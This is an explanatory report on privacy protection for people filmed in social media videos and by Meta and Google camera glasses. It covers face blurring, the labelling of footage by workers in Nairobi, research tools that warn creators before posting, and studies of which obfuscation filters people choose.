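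Adding false clues to a photograph hides its location much better than removing real ones. o3 still named the right city for 22.1% of the photographs when Xu and colleagues only removed a clue and filled the gap, compared with 13.2% when they only added a false one. The best edits also worked against models that weren't used to choose them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, named the right city 11.8% of the time, down from 44.6%.

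But false clues also mislead ordinary viewers. In a test with 20 people, viewers judged 85% of the edited pictures natural, compared with 98% of the originals, so most would not suspect anything. The deception is harmless in a holiday photo but unacceptable in footage that someone might use as evidence. A false clue would not fool a former partner who knows the street, and an invented sign might send a stranger to a real shop elsewhere.

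The method is also not yet practical for video. Shi and colleagues' system takes about 36 seconds and costs about 6 cents per picture. Processing the vlog's 600 frames separately would take six hours and cost about $39, and the false sign might change between frames. A practical version would have to generate the sign once and track it through the clip. It would also need to run on the creator's own device, because the current version sends the original picture to Google's image editor.

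## Camera glasses from Meta and Google

Most of the tools described so far work only if the person posting a video decides to use them. Meta and Google, which both make camera glasses, hide some faces without asking the wearer. Meta blurs faces in footage that contract workers label to train its AI, but some of those workers saw faces that the software had missed. Google's glasses go on sale on 10 December 2026, and the company says they remove bystanders' faces from an image before its AI model, Gemini, receives it. Neither company hides faces in the videos that wearers save, so if the vlogger films her friend through these glasses and posts the clip, the friend and everyone behind her will be as recognisable as in a phone video.

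### What workers in Nairobi saw

People use Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to film and to ask Meta's AI assistant about what they are looking at. To answer, the assistant processes speech, images and sometimes video. According to The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards*, users can't turn this processing off, and the data can go to third parties. Meta confirmed in 2024 that it trains its AI on any photo wearers take with the glasses and share with the assistant, as Android Authority notes.

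In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* reported that footage from the glasses was reaching Sama, a company in Nairobi that labelled images, video and speech for Meta. Their journalists interviewed more than 30 Sama employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared reprisals. Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments* describes the work, which included drawing boxes around objects, naming them and checking transcripts.

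Former Meta employees told the newspapers that software automatically blurs faces in this material. The workers said it sometimes left faces visible, and one former Meta employee agreed that "the algorithms sometimes miss", especially in difficult lighting.

Since the workers and a former insider gave matching accounts, the workers almost certainly saw some unblurred faces. The interviews can't show how many, and even a good detector would miss enough faces to prompt such complaints. A worker who labelled 1,000 faces a day would see about ten uncovered ones if the detector caught 99% of them, and about 130 if it caught 87%, as one detector did on difficult footage from head-worn cameras. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses* claims that nobody anonymised the footage before the workers saw it. That conflicts with the other two accounts of the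 same investigation, so the footage was more likely blurred, but not always successfully.

The workers described clips of people undressing, using the bathroom and having sex, and others in which bank cards were visible. Meta could hide a card number with a text detector and a solid mask. The intimate clips are a larger problem, because even a perfect face blur would still let a stranger watch someone undress or have sex. Many people would feel violated by that even if the stranger never learned their name. The only way to prevent it is to remove the clip before anybody watches it.

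The face blur also does little to protect the wearer, whose face the camera records only in a mirror. The footage can still show the wearer's body, home and papers. Workers who checked the assistant's answers also came across conversations about crimes, protests and sex, which editing the picture would not hide.

It is unclear how such private scenes came to be recorded. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy organisation noyb, suspects that users may not realise the camera is running when they talk to the assistant. The journalists asked Meta where the images came from, but the company did not answer directly.

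### Meta's response and the legal cases

Meta took two months to reply to the newspapers. Its written statement described how data moves from the glasses to the phone app, and referred to its AI terms and privacy policy, which mention human review but not where it takes place. The journalists also visited ten eyewear stores in Sweden, where many of the staff believed that all data stayed in the app, but the journalists' tests showed that it did not.

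Less than two months after the investigation appeared, Meta ended its contract with Sama. On 16 April, Sama told 1,108 employees that they would lose their jobs in six days. The Next Web reports that Meta said Sama had not met its standards, while Sama said it had received no warning of this. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement alleges that Meta was retaliating against workers for speaking out.

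Meta continued to review footage after ending the contract. In September, a Meta spokesperson told Fortune that, to improve its products, the company may review data from people who use its AI, as many other companies do. The spokesperson said Meta filters the data to help remove identifying information.

That statement was a response to a lawsuit that Hong (2026) describes in *‘Feeding the beast’*. The plaintiffs sued in a US federal court in California in March, alleging that Meta advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending recordings to contractors. On 31 August, they expanded the case to include bystanders. Meta denies the allegations. In early September, the case was ongoing and no court had ruled that the allegations were true.

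The friend in the vlog may notice the glasses and be happy to appear in the video. In the amended complaint, the bystanders argue that this isn't consent for Meta to collect the recording and have people overseas inspect it, because Meta makes no effort to tell bystanders about the practice. If the court agrees, a visible recording light would not be enough to protect Meta.

In early March, the ICO asked Meta how it processes, stores and reviews the footage, and Kenya's data protection commissioner announced an investigation. Neither step is a finding against the company. Petra Wierup, a lawyer at Sweden's data protection authority, said that if Meta is legally responsible for the data, EU protections must also bind its subcontractors abroad. Blurring that sometimes misses faces is unlikely to exempt the footage from those protections.

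### EgoBlur

Meta has published one blurring model for head-worn cameras, EgoBlur, which it developed for research glasses. It is unknown whether Meta used EgoBlur on the footage in Nairobi.

In tests on street footage by Buettner and colleagues, EgoBlur left more than half the faces exposed at its default threshold. That result is a poor guide to how many faces the workers saw, because street scenes contain many small, distant faces, while people in a living room are closer to the camera but often in worse light.

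In the same test, lowering the threshold hid 60 more faces but added 145 needless blurs. The lower threshold would not suit a vlogger who wants an attractive video, but it would suit material that only labellers will see, because a needless blur makes a training picture only slightly less useful. A company could also hold back any clip in which software finds a person but no face to blur. It would lose some harmless clips of people with their backs turned, but it would catch many of the faces that a detector misses in the dark.

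### What Google's glasses redact

Google announced its protections on 12 November 2026. Shahram Izadi, who leads its work on such devices, presented face redaction, a recording light and encryption as the main ones (Izadi (2026), in *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear*). Redaction happens when the wearer asks Gemini about something in view (Pogorelec (2026), in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*).

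Suppose the vlogger asks Gemini to add the date on a concert poster to her calendar while her friend stands beside the poster. The camera captures them both, software redacts the friend's face, and Gemini receives the rest of the picture. Google says it doesn't save the image in the user's Gemini history, train AI on it or use it to target advertising. The promise not to train on the image may protect the friend more than the redaction does, because training is the main reason for showing such images to people like the workers in Nairobi.

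Redaction covers only images for Gemini, not photos and videos that the wearer saves to the camera roll, according to KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, which carries a CNN report. In *Google's Smart Glasses Could Fix A Major Privacy Issue For The Public*, Stinson (2026) tells people near the glasses that they can "rest assured" about their privacy. That is too generous, since the most obvious danger to a bystander is a video that the wearer keeps or posts.

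The redaction probably happens on the glasses or the paired phone, since CNN reports that it comes before the image goes to Gemini, and Pogorelec describes it as something the glasses do. But in July, Google had not documented how it would divide processing between the glasses, the phone and its own servers, according to eWeek's *Google’s Android XR Glasses Add Tamper Detection, but Key Privacy Questions Remain* (2026). Pogorelec adds that Private AI Compute, Google's more secure system for processing personal data, is not yet available for the glasses.

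If the glasses or phone remove the friend's face, Google never receives it. If a server removed it just before passing the picture to Gemini, Google would briefly hold the original, and the friend would have to trust the company to delete it. Google encrypts data on the glasses and on its way to the phone or cloud, which helps protect against thieves and eavesdroppers, but this doesn't hide the face from Google, because Gemini has to be able to read the picture.

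It is also unclear whether "redacted" means a solid mask or only a blur, which would protect the friend less. In either case, clothes, signs and any papers on a table presumably remain visible to Gemini. In the experiment with 508 videos, hiding every detected person lowered a model's accuracy in identifying the creator's occupation by only about seven percentage points.

Redaction may make the glasses less useful to people with impaired sight, for whom a feature called Gemini Guided Vision describes the surroundings aloud. If the software also removes faces from the images this feature uses, Gemini can't tell a blind wearer whether the person in front of her is smiling. An exception for such users would help them but would expose the faces of everyone they look at.

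**Microphones.** Google also tries to keep bystanders' voices from Gemini by using directional microphones, which favour sound from the direction of the wearer's mouth. Google says they should not pick up other people's speech, according to an Ars Technica passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Pushes Privacy Angle As Gemini-Powered Smartglasses Debut* (2026). Such microphones usually make other sounds quieter without removing them entirely, so a friend speaking loudly beside the wearer might still be audible.

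This approach is better than voice anonymisation for a question to Gemini, because nobody needs the friend's words. But a vlog would be useless without the friend's half of the conversation, so the glasses presumably record her normally when they save video.

Nobody outside Google has had much chance to check any of this. *I tested Google's $395 Intelligent Eyewear smart glasses* (Brown, 2026) is based on 30 minutes with the finished product at a press event. CNN's demonstration included asking Gemini for a drink recipe based on a list of ingredients. Pogorelec calls the redaction, the microphones' focus on the wearer and the tamper detection "design intentions", and advises organisations to test them before allowing the glasses near sensitive material.

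A proper test would count how often a face reaches Gemini in dim rooms, in crowds and at the edge of the picture. Outsiders may find such a test difficult because they can't easily see what the glasses send. They could ask Gemini to describe people's expressions, but a refusal might mean only that the model has instructions not to answer.

### The recording light

For saved photos and videos, both companies rely on a light on the frame to warn bystanders. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2026) explains that the light on its second-generation glasses blinks and measures 2 millimetres, up from 0.9 on the first. If those are diameters, the new light has about five times the area. The glasses will not take photos or videos if the wearer covers the light. In July 2026, Meta announced an update that also switches off the camera if somebody has tampered with or destroyed the light, as Quiroz-Gutierrez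 (2026) reported for Fortune. Google also designed its glasses to block filming if someone covers or tampers with the light.

The light on Google's glasses comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video for the gallery, but it may stay off when the wearer asks Gemini a question. In July, Google's Juston Payne said the light should come on when someone can review the captured material later. eWeek pointed out that this might not include live images that Gemini analyses without saving. If so, the light would warn bystanders about gallery photos and videos, which aren't redacted, but they would get no warning about the redacted images that Gemini analyses.

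A light is weak protection. Blind people can't see it, and others may not notice it in sunshine or know what it means. eWeek cites a 2025 study of only 15 people, who rated purely visual signals as not very useful for distracted bystanders or those with poor sight.

People who do notice the light may be unable to act on it. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, told CNN that someone may not feel safe asking a stranger to stop recording, and that a worker may not want to confront a boss. Google has explored sending alerts to the phones of people near the glasses, but Payne said a warning can be "weirdly disempowering" for people who don't know what to do next. He doubts that Google could easily block filming in certain places, because a wearer might get round the restriction by putting their phone in airplane mode.

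Google relies partly on rules instead. Wearers must agree not to film people without permission or in sensitive places, and Google may disable the glasses of anyone who breaks these terms. Google would first have to learn of the violation, and bystanders rarely know who filmed them. Google's app store also bans apps that use the glasses' camera to live-stream on social media or identify faces in real time. This rule is easier to enforce because Google can inspect the apps.

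It doesn't stop a wearer from saving a photograph and running a face search on it later. In 2024, two Harvard students showed how quickly this can be done with Meta's glasses. Their system streamed pictures from the glasses, searched for the faces on the website PimEyes, and returned names, addresses and phone numbers from public sources, according to Biometric Update. Meta objected that the same software would work with almost any camera. That is true, but it is easier to notice a stranger pointing a phone at you than one wearing camera glasses.

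Meta has considered building a feature, known internally as NameTag, that would let wearers identify the people in front of them. The American Civil Liberties Union and 75 other organisations have urged it to abandon the plan. Google's Izadi says the company has no plans for its glasses to recognise faces.

### Who is hidden from whom

The table shows where each protection applies. Its last row is a research prototype that hides faces from the wearer too.

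| Protection | Hides the bystander from | Doesn't hide the bystander from |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's face blur | Workers who label footage, if the software finds the face | The wearer; viewers of posted videos; probably Meta's own systems |
| Google's face redaction | Gemini, if the software finds the face | The wearer; viewers of posted videos |
| Google's directional microphones | Gemini, at least partly | People nearby; probably viewers of posted videos |
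| Recording light | Nobody | Everyone, but a bystander who sees it can move away or object |
| SITARA | The wearer and viewers, until the bystander consents | Anyone with access to the unlocked video |

Both companies' face filters protect bystanders from people and systems working for the companies. Most bystanders probably have more to fear from the wearer, who may know them, and from the video's viewers, who may include a former partner or an employer. Meta and Google have a commercial reason not to hide faces from wearers and viewers, since few customers would pay $395 for glasses that blurred their own family. Meta sold more than seven million pairs of its glasses in 2025, so many bystanders lack this protection.

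SITARA tries to make consent a condition of seeing someone's face. *Consent-Driven Privacy for Smart Glasses* (2026) describes how the system blurs people at the moment of capture, can replace their faces with synthetic ones, and encrypts the visual data so that software can restore it if the person agrees. BLINDSPOT leaves bystanders visible unless they signal that they want privacy, so it can't help those who don't know about the camera.

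For a street vlog, SITARA's default is close to what most people would want. The friend can agree to appear, and the strangers behind her stay blurred without having to do anything. The developers have shown that the blurring and consent process can run on hardware based on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, though fitting them into light glasses with a tiny battery would be harder. The system can't blur a face it fails to detect, and anyone who obtained the keys could recover the original faces. The friend's consent to the vlogger also doesn't extend to every viewer, but once she has unlocked her face, the vlogger can post the clear version where her employer will see it.

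## Tools that warn before posting: Imago Obscura and EgoVeil

Meta's and Google's filters hide faces and leave everything else visible. Someone about to post a video may care more about a parcel label or the view from a window, and may not have noticed either. Warning tools check a picture or video before it is posted, point out anything that might be sensitive, and offer to hide it. Two research prototypes tailor this help to the user. Imago Obscura, which Monteiro and colleagues built for photographs, found about half the objects that people had labelled as sensitive. *EgoVeil* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system for first-person video that hid 84% of what its wearers wanted hidden. But it needed their decisions on earlier videos to do so, and they would have left about two in five of the areas it hid visible.

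### From fixed lists to reasoning

Early tools worked from a list of labels. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2017), in *Towards a Visual Privacy Advisor*, drew up 68 for photographs, including faces, tattoos, email addresses and passports, and collected 22,167 labelled pictures to train a program to predict the labels. They also asked 305 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how violated they would feel if they accidentally published each kind of information. The answers differed widely, and a minority, for example, felt especially strongly about their politics, religion or sexual orientation.

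The program's risk score for a picture combines the two:

risk = the largest value of (probability that the picture shows an item × the user's rating of that item)

Suppose the program is 99% sure that a frame of the vlog shows a face, which the user rates 2, and 70% sure that it shows a street sign, which she rates 4. Multiplying each probability by its rating gives about 2.0 for the face and 2.8 for the sign, so the frame gets the higher score, 2.8.

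A picture's score is the highest value given to any single clue, so it doesn't account for what several clues reveal together. A coat, a bus number and a shopfront might each score 1.5, and the picture would still score 1.5 even if the three together led a former partner to the friend's workplace. The program also missed small things, such as a credit card in a child's hand, and confused street signs with other signs.

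Orekondy and colleagues reported that their program followed people's privacy preferences better than the people themselves did. Participants rated how comfortable they would be sharing sample pictures, then how violated they would feel if the same kind of information got out. They seemed to underestimate the risk of family photographs and of cars with visible plates. But the two questions are different, and someone can consider family life private and still be happy to post a particular family photo. The program's advantage also depended on the measure. The version that best picked out the risky pictures had a larger average error than people did, 1.27 points compared with 1.1.

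Fixed lists are still useful because they are fast. *VPD-100K* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on 100,000 images to find 33 kinds of item, including chat windows, verification codes and receipts. It takes 7.5 milliseconds per frame, so it could check the vlog's 600 frames in under five seconds. On live-stream video, it scored 70 out of 100 for large objects but 36 for small ones.

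Newer tools instead use a vision-language model to judge whether an item matters in a particular picture. *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI* (2025) found such models poor at recognising privacy risks, even with a set of categories to guide them. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) tested newer models and found they had particular trouble with intermediate cases, where the risk comes from a combination of details.

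### How Imago Obscura works

Imago Obscura is a plug-in for the image editor Krita. It asks users why they want to share a picture and whether anything about it worries them. They can answer in their own words or mark an area of the picture.

An object detector then labels what it finds. OpenAI's GPT-4o receives the picture, the labels, the user's answers and a long checklist of sensitive things. It looks for five kinds of risk: personal details, identity, confidential information, location and bystanders. It rates each as high, medium or low and suggests who might exploit it. In one example, when a mother wants to post a photo of her child cutting a birthday cake, the tool points out that the numbered candle reveals the child's age.

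For each sensitive item, the tool proposes up to two edits from a set of nine and lists the advantages and drawbacks of each proposal. The set includes blur, pixelation, a solid mask, removing the item, and replacing it with a generated one. If the user accepts an edit, another program outlines the item and the tool applies the edit.

Some of the tool's advice is poor. In another example, it recommends blurring the notes on a whiteboard, although blur is the worst of the common ways to hide text. The tool's instructions to GPT-4o describe blurring as easy to reverse, but also tell it to prioritise aesthetics. A safer design would never offer blur for text.

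Monteiro and colleagues tested the tool on a public set of photographs in which people had marked sensitive objects. The tool found 53% of these objects, and 63% of the objects it flagged were among those marked. For every 100 sensitive objects, it would flag about 84 things, of which 53 would be right and 31 needless. The researchers consider this good enough for a tool that leaves decisions to the user. That is reasonable for needless warnings, which a user can dismiss, but less so for the 47 sensitive objects that the tool does not flag.

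### What changed for its users

Fifteen people aged 18 to 31, all students or researchers, tried the tool for about an hour. Each brought two photos they had already posted and two they had held back because of privacy concerns. They did not have to edit any of the photos.

Participants agreed that the tool helped them recognise privacy risks in their images, with an average rating of 4.5 on a five-point scale. One had never considered that flags could reveal the places she visited. Another remembered that someone in the background of a photo he had already posted cared a great deal about privacy, and said he would blur that person if he posted it again.

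The tool also made the withheld photos seem much safer. Before and after editing each photo with it, participants rated how far they agreed that the photo contained risks that made them hesitate to share it. Agreement fell by an average of 2.3 points for withheld photos and hardly changed for those already posted. Participants thought the edited photos expressed what they wanted to share about as well as the originals.

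Participants felt safer, but nobody checked whether their photos were safer or whether they went on to post them. No comparison group used an ordinary editor or a printed checklist, so some of the gain may have come from spending an hour thinking about privacy. A tool that finds only half the sensitive objects could easily reassure people too much. This danger is smaller for the withheld photos, since their owners already knew what worried them and could tell the tool.

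Some participants disliked the edits. One said there would be no point in posting a picture that had been changed a lot. Another wanted to replace a younger sibling with a different person, then chose a pet instead because it seemed less deceptive.

**What video would add.** A video version would have to track each item, so that a sign visible for three seconds produces one warning instead of 90. It would have to notice changes to an item, such as somebody unlocking a phone. It would also have to check the soundtrack and combine clues that appear at different times. A shop sign at the start of the vlog may be revealing only once the friend says, 15 seconds later, that she is late for work.

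### How EgoVeil learns what to hide

Wang and Zhang designed EgoVeil for camera glasses, to hide private details from AI assistants while leaving enough of the scene visible for the assistants to be useful. People could use the same method to check a video before posting it.

They began by asking ten people to record their daily lives with Ray-Ban Meta glasses. The participants produced about six hours of video, marked everything they wanted hidden and explained why. Some hid the address labels on parcels, while others didn't mind showing an unopened parcel. Most were willing to show an ordinary computer desktop, but one person hid a desktop because it showed favourite cartoon characters. Another considered shaking their legs a bad habit and hid them in scenes where they did it, a choice that no fixed list of things to hide would cover.

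EgoVeil reaches its decisions in several steps:

1. A program divides the frame into numbered regions, about 16 on average.
2. A vision-language model describes each region in neutral terms, such as "shipping label, partly readable, name and home address, near a front door". Its instructions forbid it to copy out the actual name or address.
3. The system searches the wearer's past decisions for up to three about similar regions.
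4. A language model trained on other people's decisions gives one score to hiding the region and another to keeping it visible.
5. If the scores are far apart, the system takes the better option. If they are close, it asks the wearer and stores the answer for next time.

For example, with a threshold of 0.5, the system would hide a region that scored 1.9 for hiding and 0.4 for keeping. If the scores were 1.1 and 0.9, it would ask the user. If a new answer contradicts an old one about the same situation, the system stops using the old one.

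In video, EgoVeil tracks each region and reuses its decision for up to two seconds before checking again. This saves a lot of computing, but if a phone screen changes from a map to a private message just after a check, the message could stay visible for up to 60 frames. In a finished recording, the software could go back and cover those frames.

### EgoVeil's accuracy and its cost

For each of the ten participants, Wang and Zhang trained the system on the other nine, then tested it on that person's clips. It processed the clips in order and could use only decisions from earlier ones. The comparison below includes an ordinary vision-language model that they simply asked which regions to hide.

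| System | Share of private regions it hid | Share of hidden regions that were private |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 7.9% | 43.0% |
| Ordinary model with the wearer's past decisions | 25.4% | 17.6% |
| EgoVeil's approach without past decisions | 61.6% | 16.0% |
| EgoVeil | 84.4% | 58.0% |

The study's main result is a "balanced accuracy" of 91.9%, which gives equal weight to private and harmless regions. This figure makes the system sound better than it would seem in use. At the rates in the table, for every 100 private regions, EgoVeil would hide about 84, leave 16 exposed and also hide about 61 harmless ones.

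Even this performance assumes the wearer has confirmed every decision about the earlier clips, and EgoVeil would work much less well for a new user. In a separate test on the last fifth of each person's clips, EgoVeil without history hid 25% of the private regions, and fewer than 4% of the regions it hid were private. With the full history, those figures rose to 92% and 40%. People who post one video a month might give up long before the tool had enough history to work well.

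Hiding regions made the videos somewhat less useful. On 50 of them, one model's score on questions about everyday details, such as where the wearer had put a phone, fell from 49.3% to 42.7%, and another model's fell from 55.3% to 52.0%.

The study includes no user ratings of EgoVeil. Wang and Zhang simulated the wearers' replies from the marks they had already made, because the system needs too much computing to run live. They measured privacy only on selected frames, so the results do not show how often EgoVeil would miss something private in a whole video.

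### Checking the vlog

Suppose the vlogger runs the clip of her friend through a tool that combines the two designs. She types that the video will be public and that the friend does not want her own employer or a former partner to find her through it.

The tool flags the shop sign with a note that it shows where the friend was, and suggests covering the whole sign. The warning is correct, and the vlogger might not have noticed the sign without it.

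The tool misses a street name on the corner. The vlogger has kept street names visible in all her earlier videos, which counts towards keeping this one visible too. The two scores are far apart, and the tool does not prompt her. Its memory contains the vlogger's preferences, but the person at risk is her friend. Personalisation can make this kind of error more likely, and the simplest remedy is to let the friend check the video too.

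The tool also flags the face of a model on an advertising poster as a bystander's. The warning is needless, and the vlogger dismisses it.

### Too many warnings, or too much confidence

A needless warning wastes a few seconds, or spoils a little of the picture if the user accepts the edit. Warnings do more harm when they are so frequent that people stop reading them. Neither study ran long enough to measure this, but there was a hint of it when Monteiro and colleagues gave experienced image editors a printed list of privacy risks. One editor found it helpful but said she would read it once and "not really read it again".

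At EgoVeil's rate of 16 regions every two seconds, the 20-second vlog requires about 160 decisions. If the tool asked about the least certain 5%, the vlogger would have to answer eight questions. In Wang and Zhang's test, the system would have been wrong on about 40% of such questions, compared with 16% of questions chosen at random. About three of the eight answers would therefore correct a mistake. But if 16% of all decisions are wrong, the clip contains about 25 mistakes, and the tool would not ask about the other 22.

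Asking about more regions would catch more mistakes but tire the user sooner. *Unsafe2Safe* (2026), which edits images automatically, tells its model to flag even ambiguous or barely visible items. That makes sense when software handles every flag, but a vlogger who had to review them all would soon start clicking "ignore". A tool for vloggers should show one warning per object, put the most serious first, and remember which warnings the user has dismissed for the current video without applying those choices to the next one.

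Tailoring warnings to the audience can also reduce needless ones. The blind and visually impaired participants in *Are You Comfortable Sharing It?* (2026) were consistently more comfortable sharing pictures with family and friends than with strangers. The study recommends one-click settings that choose suitable filters for each audience. But a "friends" setting could be dangerous for someone whose former partner is still on their friends list.

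A missed risk can do far more harm than a needless warning, especially if the tool has encouraged the owner to post. Some of Monteiro and colleagues' participants expected to share fewer pictures because they had become more aware of the risks, while others felt more confident because they believed the tool had dealt with everything.

Checking a photo again after editing can reduce false confidence. The tool in Jin, Li and Sun's *VeilLens* (2026) lets users choose how precisely a photo may reveal its location, for example the city but not the street. It removes the clues they select, then uses a model to check whether the edited photo still reveals too much. If so, the tool looks for more clues, and if it runs out of attempts, it reports that it could not verify the protection.

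Even with these checks, a model can still locate many of the edited photos. Jin and colleagues edited 500 street pictures to stop models from placing them within 10 kilometres of the right spot. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 74.4% of the originals and 36.4% of the edited versions. The edits cut guesses within half a kilometre by a larger proportion, from 40.2% to 14.6%. Asking an image generator to remove the clues worked almost as well, with 38.2% of guesses within 10 kilometres and 17.4% within half a kilometre.

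A "no risks found" message is therefore misleading. It would be more honest to list what the tool checked and what it didn't, for example "faces, signs and screens checked; speech, clothes and your other videos not checked". This matters most to blind users, who can't check the picture themselves.

### Who reads the video first

A warning tool has to examine the details that its user wants to hide. Imago Obscura sends the picture to GPT-4o, so someone who wants to hide the notes on a whiteboard has to share them with OpenAI first. It also sends the user's reasons for hiding things, and a reason such as "My friend's former partner must not find out where she works" may be more sensitive than anything in the picture. Monteiro and colleagues left the risk from AI companies out of their analysis, and acknowledge that people who distrust those companies will not use the tool.

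How much this matters depends on whom the user fears. A vlogger worried about a friend's former partner may reasonably let a company's server process the clip for a few seconds, but a protester who fears that the authorities could demand the company's records should not. The objection is also weaker for material the user will publish anyway than for whatever she cuts or covers, which the platform would never receive if she edited the video on her own device.

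The usual reply is that the tool can run locally, as EgoVeil is designed to do. Its vision-language model and its decision model each have eight billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* also trained a model of that size to judge combined risks, and describes it as small enough for practical use.

Such models are still large for a phone. At the common 16 bits per parameter, each takes about 16 gigabytes of memory, not counting the programs that outline and track regions. Compressing them to 4 bits per parameter would cut this to about 4 gigabytes, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. Wang and Zhang leave compression to future work. They also suggest getting help from the cloud, which would raise the original objection again.

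Software has more time to check a video before it is posted than to process live video from glasses. A vlogger's phone could run a small detector like the one from Hu and colleagues to catch faces, screens and signs immediately, and her laptop could make the harder judgements overnight.

Jin and colleagues assume that VeilLens runs in a secure environment that leaks nothing, but their standard version sends pictures to GPT-5 through a commercial service. They also tested a model on their own hardware, which comes closer to meeting this assumption.

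Even with local processing, EgoVeil's memory gradually becomes a list of what its owner wants to hide and why, including the legs she is embarrassed about and the messages she covers. Anyone who gets into the device could read this list, perhaps including the former partner she is hiding from. The tool should encrypt the list, keep it out of automatic backups, and let her delete it.

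## What people who post videos ask for: two interview studies

Warning tools and automatic masks protect people only if creators use them, and most creators would come across them only in apps they already have. In two interview studies from China, many participants said they wanted platforms and editing software to find and hide revealing details in their videos. Neither study measured how many people would use such a feature. Experiments with photographs suggest that people tend to choose filters for how good they look rather than how well they work.

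### What the 60 judges asked for

After the 508-video test, Zhang and colleagues interviewed the 60 human judges online about their own posting habits, how much they worried about viewers inferring private facts, and what protection they wanted.

The interviewees' most common technical requests were for tools that would automatically find and blur critical information, mask faces, obscure signs or change voices. They also wanted to control who could see a video, usually by limiting it to people they knew, and to turn off location tags. Some wanted the platform to check videos for leaks and warn the creator, who would then decide what to do. One suggested that the platform do more of this checking by hand, which would mean showing the unedited video to strangers.

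These requests fit the way the judges had worked. Two judges described searching the videos for banners, road signs, logos, landmarks and the like, and 72% of the reasons the judges gave for their guesses involved people. Hiding people and signs would have made their task much harder. In the object-hiding experiment, a vision-language model seemed to depend much less on visible people, so the tools the judges asked for may protect less against a platform's software than against human viewers.

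Some participants thought protection was the user's own job. One said that the best protection "lies with oneself", but this person did not post videos. Another knew that a video would reveal the creator's school but thought the consequences were too minor to need protection.

### What 17 users already do

For *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people for about half an hour each on what AI models could learn from social media videos. Fourteen talked about models working out locations. One was "dumbfounded" when a model named the right street from a photo of a pigeon.

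Ten of the 17 interviewees expected platforms and editing software to protect their privacy automatically. One wanted software to point out private details and offer to replace, hide or delete them. Another hoped that Jianying, a Chinese video editor with AI functions, would remind users to cover things. Others proposed a single button that removes sensitive details before upload, or a warning that appears when the user clicks "publish".

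One participant wanted platforms to put mosaics over risky areas, but also wanted apps to promise not to read users' information. Software can meet both requests only if it checks the video on the user's own device.

Seven participants said they altered content before sharing it, mostly with mosaics or blur, and one also removed revealing parts of the sound. This number probably overstates how many people routinely protect their videos, because one of the seven said they currently take no measures for personal content, and another described a picture for a medical consultation.

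Leaving things out was more common. Ten participants chose carefully what to film or upload, and four limited their audience, for example by sharing only with close friends or using tags that few people would search for. One suggested posting about a trip a few days later, from somewhere else, which hides the creator's current location without editing the video.

Participants disagreed about how well mosaics work. Four thought they offered some protection, and one of them said they worked "about 80% of the time", though not for famous landmarks. Four, including one who also said mosaics helped, doubted that their precautions would hold up against advanced AI. Two valued precautions mainly for peace of mind. The 80% figure is a guess, and no single figure could be right, because a mosaic that hides a random number may leave a printed sentence or a friend's face recognisable.

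A product manager said that many people give up some of their privacy because it is very hard to hide various kinds of information in a video of several minutes, though it is easy to put a mosaic on a picture. A three-minute video at 30 frames a second has 5,400 frames. With tracking, the creator doesn't have to mask each frame by hand, but spending one second checking each frame would still take an hour and a half.

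### How far to trust the interviews

The interviews can't show how common these wishes are. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* does not report how many of the 60 judges made each request, and the judges were young and nearly all had a degree. *Through Their Eyes* gives numbers, but its participants answered posters on online platforms, and 11 of them were students. Even in a random sample, 10 out of 17 would be consistent with anything from about 36% to 78% of the population.

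The two studies also aren't independent. Shuning Zhang of Tsinghua University is the first author of both, several other researchers worked on both, and all the participants were Chinese. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams in different countries would be.

The setting probably encouraged people to ask for protection. The judges had just spent a session guessing strangers' incomes and home towns, and the interviewers asked what protection they wanted given what such guesses could reveal. Someone posting a funny clip is in a different frame of mind. *Through Their Eyes* acknowledges that its participants may have misremembered what they did or given answers that made them look good.

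Neither study measured whether people would use a tool, pay for it or accept a worse-looking video. The interviews are more useful for identifying the obstacles people face. For example, the product manager's point about long videos is valid regardless of how many people share it, and a designer can act on it.

### What viewers accept

People post videos for others to enjoy, so it is hard to persuade them to use a filter that spoils the picture. Li, Vishwamitra and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness and Users’ Experience of Obfuscation as a Privacy-Enhancing Technology*, tested this on 271 people in the United States. Each participant saw 14 photographs of small groups, with a different treatment applied to one person in each. For each photograph, they tried to pick that person out from three portraits, or answered "none of the above", and rated the photograph. At the end, they chose the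 treatment they would most like to use on photos they posted.

The last column of the table covers only the 81 participants who had once held back a photo for privacy reasons and said they would post it if they could alter it. An avatar is a cartoon-like figure that replaces the person in the image.

| Treatment | Viewers identified the person correctly | Would choose it for their own photos | Would choose it for a photo they had held back |
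|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 23% | 1% |
| Pixelated face | 72% | 7% | 9% |
| Blurred face | 64% | 15% | 26% |
| Avatar face | 47% | 9% | 17% |
| Solid mask on the face | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Avatar for the whole body | 33% | 12% | 16% |
| Solid mask on the whole body | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Person removed and background filled in | 19% | 11% | 15% |

Face blur was the most popular alteration, although it barely hid people's identity. Solid masks hid it far better, but hardly anyone wanted them. On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with the photo was 4.8 when it was unaltered, 4.2 with a pixelated face and 2.4 with a solid mask over the whole body. The same team's *Blur vs. Block* (2017), a smaller experiment with 53 people, also found that solid blocks hid identity better than blur but were the least liked.

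Avatars and complete removal were the best compromises. They protected people much better than blur, and a fair number of participants were willing to use them. One participant liked that the avatar kept the picture "lighthearted". But both are harder to keep consistent in video.

Many of the experienced editors Monteiro and colleagues studied chose blur or pixelation out of habit, even when other methods would have worked better. In *Are You Comfortable Sharing It?*, blind and visually impaired participants preferred blur to pixelation for hiding identity information, though blur is usually the worse choice for text. People given only a menu of filters will therefore often choose a weak one.

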